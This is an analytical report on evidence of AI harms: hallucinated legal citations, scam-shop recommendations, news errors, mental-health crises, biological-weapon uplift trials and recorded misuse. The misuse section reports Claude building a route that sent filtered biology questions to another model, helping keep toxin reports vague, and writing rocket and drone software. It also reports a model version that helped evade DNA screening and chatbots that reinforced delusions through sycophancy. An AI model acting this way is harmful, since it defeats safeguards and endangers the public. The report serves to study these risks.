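- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

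If every case in the database had cost $39,000, the total would be about $91 million. That is probably too high for the legal fees, since many of the penalties are much smaller, but it leaves out what clients lose when their cases fail, and what people without lawyers lose when they damage a good claim by citing cases that don't exist. People without lawyers make up a large part of the British evidence. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Lee's collection is looser than Charlotin's, since it includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that these shares can't show which group makes more mistakes.

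Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," but Lee now writes that the problem is still significant. In February 2025, Lee knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. Charlotin is probably right about the frequency, at least for errors that judges catch, because courts in the United States alone take in millions of new cases a year. These errors can still be disastrous for the people whose cases they ruin.

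### Fake shops and bad money advice

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers over two rounds. Risky sites appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's, and in about 9% overall. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

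An answer counted as risky even if the chatbot mentioned a risky site only to warn against it. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned the shopper away. Since 9% of all answers were risky, chatbots recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers (9% × 57%).

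Podqi's definition of risk also covers suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned web addresses. Nobody can lose money at an abandoned address today, though a scammer could buy it later. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* counts only links to sites that attackers control. The security firm found them in 1.7% of nearly 3,000 answers, mostly to questions about how to reach a company's website or log in to an account. Both firms sell protection against fake sites, so they have a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

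The choice of questions affects the results here as much as it did in the medical tests. Risky sites appeared in 16% of Podqi's answers about regional shops and international delivery, partly because the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. They appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, which took place in the same month, so a single test can go out of date quickly.

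Podqi did not measure how many shoppers would have clicked on a link or lost money. Ordinary search engines can also lead people to fake shops. To estimate how much risk chatbots add, researchers would need to give one group of shoppers a chatbot and another a search engine, then compare how many in each group tried to pay a fake shop.

Bad financial advice can cost people money even when no scammer is involved. In *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, the British consumer group Which? describes asking six AI tools 40 questions on subjects including personal finance, law and travel. In one question, Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*, the researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that might have led the user to break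 tax rules.

### Why the Uswitch survey is weak evidence

A survey by Uswitch, a British price comparison service, seems to provide the missing numbers on actual harm. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 23% of AI users said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem, and more than five million people in Britain had been harmed this way.

The published account omits the sample size, the question wording and how Uswitch found its respondents. It's also unclear who counts as an AI user. The five million figure fits if the 23% applies only to the 43% of UK adults who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, since 23% of that group is about 5.4 million people. If the 23% applied to everyone who uses AI, the total would be larger.

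"A real problem" is a broad category too. Of the people who reported one, 30% mentioned embarrassment and 25% mentioned financial losses. So perhaps 6% of the users (23% × 25%) lost money, and a loss could be £5 or £5,000. Respondents also had to judge whether the chatbot was to blame, and the survey doesn't compare these problems with those caused by bad advice from friends or websites. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people believe a chatbot has caused them problems, but it's a poor basis for estimating how much harm chatbots have done.

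### Errors in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much more careful study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each answer was accurate and properly sourced, gave enough context, and separated opinion from fact. The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025.

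*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

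20% is a better estimate than 45% of how often chatbots misinform people, because an answer with a missing or wrong source is hard to check but may still be true. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU report argues that publishers need more control over how assistants use their content. That doesn't make the journalists' ratings wrong, but it would be useful for people with no stake in the outcome to repeat the test.

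The models in that study are now more than a year old. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described a newer test, run with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, put them to chatbots and search engines, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. Models may have improved, but the two tests measure different skills, and a chatbot that rejects well-known propaganda can still get the details of yesterday's budget wrong.

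Neither test measures harm. Most people who read a wrong detail about a budget will never act on it, and any damage comes from many slightly misinformed people voting or arguing based on what they read.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

People also confide in chatbots, sometimes when they are in serious danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal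 planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change these estimates greatly. Suppose 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and the detection system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of all users. The system would then report 0.15%, and nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. A system that missed most of the real cases could report the same figure.

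The 0.15% measures need. It includes people who were suicidal long before they opened ChatGPT, some of whom may have got good help there. Measuring harm requires examining the answers. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader rated 91% of its answers as meeting the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% is therefore not the failure rate in ordinary use. The standards are also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71–77% of the time.

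OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI later estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The most dependent users probably have the longest conversations, so an average over all users could look good even if these users get the worst answers.

### Studies of heavy use

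The best-known controlled study of heavy use is a four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned about 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to talk about different kinds of subjects. By the end, participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

The trial can't show that heavy use caused loneliness, because the researchers randomised the type of conversation but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

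*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots at two points in time. Its title states that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. But among people who kept using a chatbot, the study found no significant link between how intensely they used it at first and their later well-being, after controlling for initial well-being (estimate −0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). Both findings can be true if chatbots reduce human contact but also help in some other way. The indirect effect could also be too small to show up in the overall link. Because people chose whether to have an AI companion, differences between users could explain part of the result.

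### The lawsuits

Several families, including the parent mentioned earlier, have sued OpenAI over suicides. By February 2026, a court had brought a number of mental health cases together in a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out much of what happened, which is a fair point even though it serves the company's interest.

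On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Using it to plan violence would be misuse. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

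OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with states on industry-wide rules.

These suits rely on consumer protection law. The Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) summarises the claim as being that OpenAI hurt children and deceived adults. A state could win by proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, without showing that ChatGPT raised the number of suicides. A win would therefore be weaker evidence of the total harm than it might seem.

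### Why cases can't show the effect on suicide

The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, their suicide rate matches the world's, and chatbots have no effect on it:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 suicides a year

That is about 250 a day. If one in ten of these people had told a chatbot about their distress, there would be about 9,000 such chat histories every year, and some would contain terrible answers. This would be true even if chatbots had no overall effect on the number of deaths.

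Suppose chatbots either raise or lower the suicide rate by 1%, which means 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year. In either case, grieving families would find disturbing conversations and could file dozens or even hundreds of lawsuits. The people a chatbot had talked out of suicide would mostly go unnoticed, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

The 90,000 is only a rough baseline, since chatbot users differ from the world population in age, income and country. National suicide rates also change for many other reasons, so a rise or fall after ChatGPT's release wouldn't settle the question.

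A single case can still prove that a product failed. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging someone to die, its maker should fix the product regardless of how it affected other users. But timing alone is weak evidence that a chatbot caused harm. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit by David Rosenthal, who alleges that he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. People often seek advice because they are already getting worse, so a crisis can follow the first conversation even if the conversation didn't cause it.

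A randomised rollout could measure the effect of a particular safeguard. OpenAI might give a new way of responding to distress to a random half of its users first and to everyone else later, then compare deaths in the two groups. Because suicide is rare, a one-year trial would need roughly 18 million people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change. Few researchers could run a trial that large, but OpenAI could because it has 900 million weekly users. If the trial included only users with signs of suicidal planning, and their yearly risk was 100 times the average, about 180,000 people per group would be enough.

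The practical obstacles are serious. Someone would have to link accounts to death records without exposing private conversations, and it would be wrong to delay a safeguard already known to save lives. Researchers could measure hospital visits for self-harm instead of deaths, which are less common, so a smaller trial could detect a change. Even then, the result would show only whether one version of ChatGPT is safer than another.

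To compare people's mental health with and without chatbots, researchers need some people to gain or lose access for reasons unrelated to their mental health. If one country barred teenagers from companion chatbots and a similar country did not, researchers could compare how self-harm among teenagers changed in each. This would be less reliable than a randomised trial, because something else might change in one of the countries at the same time, but far more informative than many more case histories.

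### Harms without an identifiable victim

Some harms are too spread out for anyone to sue over. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The invented references disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars, so other researchers may lose recognition without knowing it.

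This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most diffuse harms, because a researcher can check whether a cited paper exists. It's far harder to know what effect the fake citations had. Most probably wasted a few minutes of someone's time, but a few may have supported a false claim that later papers repeated. Consultants can pass errors on too. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a report by the consulting and accounting firm that turned out to be full of AI hallucinations. A client who relied on it might make a worse decision and never trace the mistake back to a chatbot.

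Lost skill is even harder to see. A junior lawyer who lets a chatbot do all the research may never learn to notice when a case sounds wrong, and then can't catch the chatbot's mistakes. Researchers could measure this by training some people with AI and others without it, then testing both groups without AI. If the group trained with AI scored lower, that would be a loss, though perhaps one worth accepting if those people will always have a reliable tool.

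Small losses can also add up to a total that is hard to interpret. If bad answers cost each of a billion users one hour a year, they would lose about 114,000 years in total. Some people would treat that as comparable to a large number of deaths, since it equals the length of more than 1,400 eighty-year lives, while others would say that no number of wasted hours is as bad as a death.

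## Testing whether models help people make biological weapons

To learn whether language models make a biological attack more likely, researchers run uplift trials, in which some people get a model, others get only the internet, and both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. Models help beginners a great deal with written biology problems, but in the largest laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 helped beginners only slightly, if at all. Trained biologists write better plans with a model, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of whether a model also helps them carry out those plans.

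### How an uplift trial works

Researchers must first decide what kind of attacker they are worried about. They often study beginners, because there are so many of them and lack of skill may be what holds them back. Trained biologists start much closer to a working weapon, but they are harder to recruit. Either way, the participants are volunteers doing a legitimate job, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real attackers.

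The control group gets the resources people would otherwise have used, normally the internet without AI. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. The comparison also measures what AI adds in total, but before a release, a company needs to know what its new model adds to the models people can already use, which may be much less.

No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers choose a task that needs similar knowledge or skill but can't hurt anyone. Written tasks are cheap and quick to mark. Laboratory tasks are slow and expensive, but they also test tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

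Researchers also have to define success. Completing the whole task is the measure closest to real danger, but few beginners complete it, and a trial with few successes may miss a real effect. Partial scores are more sensitive, although someone who gets nine steps out of ten right may still end up with nothing. In many trials, researchers also switch off the model's safeguards, so the results apply to someone who has got past them rather than to an ordinary customer.

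### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to models and 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked independently on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

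Staff gave participants safety training but no technical help, so participants had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to request. The internet-only group could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but could not post questions or send messages, and the researchers blocked the group's access to every AI tool they knew of. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

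The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

Almost everyone had expected a different result. The table compares the actual result with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

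| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result is strong evidence against effects as large as predicted. If 27% of people with models could finish, seeing only four successes among 77 would be almost impossible. The result is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

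Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given their data and statistical assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that models made success more likely.

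At the bottom of the interval, models would cut the chance of success by about a quarter, and at the top they would more than double it. The trial therefore does not establish whether models helped at all. It does make a fourfold effect on a typical task unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out an effect that large for later models, or for trained virologists using any model.

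For the core tasks together, beginners with models were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to finish as those with the internet alone, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Out of 1,000 similar beginners, about 66 would finish with the internet alone. With models, the central estimate is 87, and the interval runs from about 45 to 155.

Some results suggest that models helped people get further. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended regularly, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, whose reasons for leaving may have been related to their group.

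The participants' own experience was less favourable. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were at a disadvantage. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Poor use of the models may also explain some of the result, since 40% of the people who had them never uploaded an image, though several tasks depended on things they could photograph.

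The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials illegally, and attempted separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But they could work only in four-hour sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend years.

A smaller laboratory study had a similar result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which ten beginners tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. People with a model did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A trial that small could hardly have found a significant difference, since with two groups of five, even four successes against one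 would not be enough.

### Written tests

The first large trials with people, in 2024, used written tasks and found no clear effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research organisation, compared plans for biological attacks written with and without models. The two sets of plans were about equally viable, though the models' refusals hindered some participants. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, it raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested such old models.

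A newer study found a large effect on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. The researchers reported that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it was. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4.

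On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with language models and 5.1% without them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so these results don't show that the novices were equivalent to virologists. The sample is also narrow, because ten people without a science background answered most types of question and the other 47 typically completed a single computing task each.

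The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Models also did better alone in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, but there the people using them did no better than the control group. The difference may arise because a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, whereas a participant in this study could paste in a complete question and copy the answer.

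One result suggests that much of the models' benefit came from helping people find information. In a long virology task, novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, which is no real difference. The researchers had given participants the main scientific paper on the method, so nobody had to search for it. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to answer.

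Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They take this to mean that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because people answering test questions may never have asked for anything a safeguard should block. Developers have also added stricter biology filters since then.

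The written and laboratory studies used many of the same models, so better models probably don't explain the difference in results. A correct answer was enough in the written study, but participants in the laboratory also had to recognise wrong answers, choose the right materials and keep cells alive for weeks. Written tests are still useful for ruling out danger, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much in the laboratory, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model can help there.

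### Trials with trained biologists

Companies also run trials with people who have biology PhDs and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with no weapons background up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

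The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these fatal errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.37 on a scale where 1 is a perfect plan. But none produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two fatal errors. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 fatal errors would be notable.

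The drop in fatal errors matters even though a plan with four would fail, as would one with seven, because people can find and correct errors, and a team with four to fix has less work left. The numbers are noisy, though. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days rather than three. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors on five plans it wrote without human help, so the biologists may have added very little to what the model could do alone.

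Anthropic got a more worrying result with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' pairs beat all three specialists' pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

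If a model can replace a specialist in protecting a crop, it might also replace one for someone planning an attack. But there were only six pairs, and even if all were equally good, the general pairs would take the top two places by luck one time in five. In September, Anthropic ran the exercise again with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Everyone in both exercises had a model, so neither measured how much the model helped compared with the internet alone.

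Anthropic also asked five three-person teams to plan a catastrophic biological attack using Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The company concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the world's leading specialists in developing new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially improve its chances of success. The company restricted public access to the model's advanced biology capabilities.

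The newest Claude results come from November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology safeguards on the public version, Fable. Results for Mythos therefore indicate what someone might do with Fable after getting past its safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on two exercises. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

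The participants' statements are weaker evidence than a control group would provide, because people are poor judges of what they could have done without a tool. The feasibility scores suggest that Mythos 5.2 mostly helps people produce an unworkable plan faster. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but doubts that tests like these would give warning before a model crosses it.

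The best independent evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, comes from tests of the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. SecureBio also found that one early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. The company rates the model's biological and chemical capabilities as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

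Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests of the model, two by OpenAI and one by Sequitur Research. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. In the other, it must try to invent new methods in computational biology. In Sequitur's test, it runs a simulated laboratory. All three are harder and more realistic than multiple-choice questions, and Sequitur's test also measures whether a model could do some of the work itself, which uplift trials usually don't measure. But none of the three measures what a person can achieve with the model in a real laboratory.

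### What the trials imply about the risk

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the evidence for alarm was weak. They examined two ways AI might increase the danger: chatbots could supply information and help with planning, and specialised biology tools could help design new pathogens. They judged existing studies to be at an early stage and often speculative or limited in method, and concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk.

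The worry about chatbots assumes that a lack of information stops people from making weapons. If the main obstacles are materials, equipment and practical skill, a model could answer every written question correctly and hardly change the number of attacks. The Active Site trial supports this view for beginners. Participants had materials, equipment and as many answers as they wanted, and about 95% still failed.

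Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about immediate risk is out of date, since it concerned the models of 2024. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Fable 5 as able to outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Peppin and colleagues also argued more generally that anyone warning of a risk should specify how it would arise and then test each step, and that still seems right. The recent evidence meets this standard better, but it lacks tests of trained people doing laboratory work, which is a large gap.

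One of the Active Site trial's senior authors drew lessons from it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result, which seems reasonable given how far off the forecasts were. But the trial covered only one kind of threat, a beginner using AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts develop something new would be much harder, because such teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define, and the research needs closer oversight.

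Many people who worry about biological weapons think that experts matter more than beginners. An expert can notice a bad answer, ask a better follow-up question and supply the practical skill that a chatbot lacks. But there are far fewer experts, and they may gain less from a model because they already know more. Suppose 1,000 beginners attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten experts do, each with a 10% chance (these numbers are invented). Each group would produce one successful attack on average, and a 1.42-fold uplift would add the same amount to both. Which group matters more depends on how many people try and how much a model helps them. A risk model from GovAI, a research organisation, is an attempt to quantify this, and records of real attempts at misuse provide some evidence about who tries.

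The trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and companies have released several stronger generations of models since. By contrast, SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. A company can fit that kind of test into a release schedule, but not an eight-week trial that took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run.

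METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a leading AI company, and METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. The proposal works best for models that stay on a company's own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem six months after release. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so waiting for the next trial is much riskier.

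A laboratory trial with trained biologists would be the most useful next step. It could use harmless tasks like those in the Active Site trial, but it would need a different measure of success. If most biologists can finish the work without a model, completion rates will show almost no uplift even if the model saves them months. Researchers could instead measure how long the work takes and how many attempts it needs. They could also include some tasks outside each person's specialty, where a model could supply the most missing expertise.

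## Counting recorded misuse in attacks, cybercrime and fraud

Researchers study actual misuse through company investigations, police cases and fraud complaints, whereas uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with a model. These records document thousands of organisations whose data hackers stole with AI's help, tens of thousands of fraud victims, and around a dozen terrorist plots. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which a model helped.

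A count of misuse can include attempts, completed acts, or only the acts that a model made possible. If a man asks a chatbot how to build a bomb and police arrest him the next day, that is an attempt. If he sets off a bomb before the arrest, it is a completed act, but the model made it possible only if he couldn't have found the instructions elsewhere. Investigators can usually tell from messages and physical evidence whether someone tried and whether they succeeded, but rarely what the person would have done without the model.

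### Biological and conventional weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biology cases, including the bird flu and chikungunya projects. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. The scientists' motives are unknown, so the evidence is of potential rather than confirmed misuse.

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's filter blocked every exchange about the grant application. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developers built a way to send blocked questions to a competitor's model. They told Claude this was a fix for over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests), and Claude wrote much of the later code for it. Claude also helped edit the project's research documents. Claude itself therefore seems to have contributed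 little to the science, but nobody outside the project knows what the other model contributed.

Claude did more in a third case. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The project aimed to identify genes whose removal weakens the virus, which is also useful to someone who wants to strengthen it. But the application came from a laboratory that reported having high-containment facilities, so its staff could probably have written one themselves, though more slowly.

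The last two cases concern toxins. One researcher built a system for designing molecules based on animal venoms. The stated goal was new medicines such as painkillers, but the system also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through because it is meant to stop beginners from making known weapons.

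Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were real-world evidence for concerns about bad actors covertly using advanced AI. The findings are strong evidence of covert use but much weaker evidence of bad actors, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

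Intent is much clearer in the conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which seems to have failed, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. A small Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick human targets without a person's approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

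Both groups already had hardware and relevant expertise, so Claude mainly saved them programming work. That could still matter a lot to a group with rocket parts but few engineers. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group put a working weapon into service, so these cases are well-documented attempts rather than completed attacks.

### Terrorist and other violent plots

Since the start of 2025, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) analyses twelve plots that chatbots supported. It opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that AI played a part in the potential planning.

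We can't tell from a dozen plots involving AI how much chatbots increase terrorism, because people who plan attacks also use popular technology for ordinary reasons. Suppose police uncover 50 plots, and a quarter of the plotters use chatbots as other people use search engines. Investigators would then find about 12 plots involving AI even if chatbots hadn't helped any of the plotters. The number would also rise as chatbots became more popular.

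Some recorded cases involve completed attacks. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports on a deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT beforehand. The finding doesn't establish that the cell needed ChatGPT, since terrorists were building bombs long before chatbots existed.

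Technical help matters less in a shooting, because someone with a gun needs little expertise to attack a campus. According to an account on the website of the US House Homeland Security Committee, the suspected gunman in a deadly attack at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, the more important questions may be whether the chatbot encouraged him and whether OpenAI could have warned the police.

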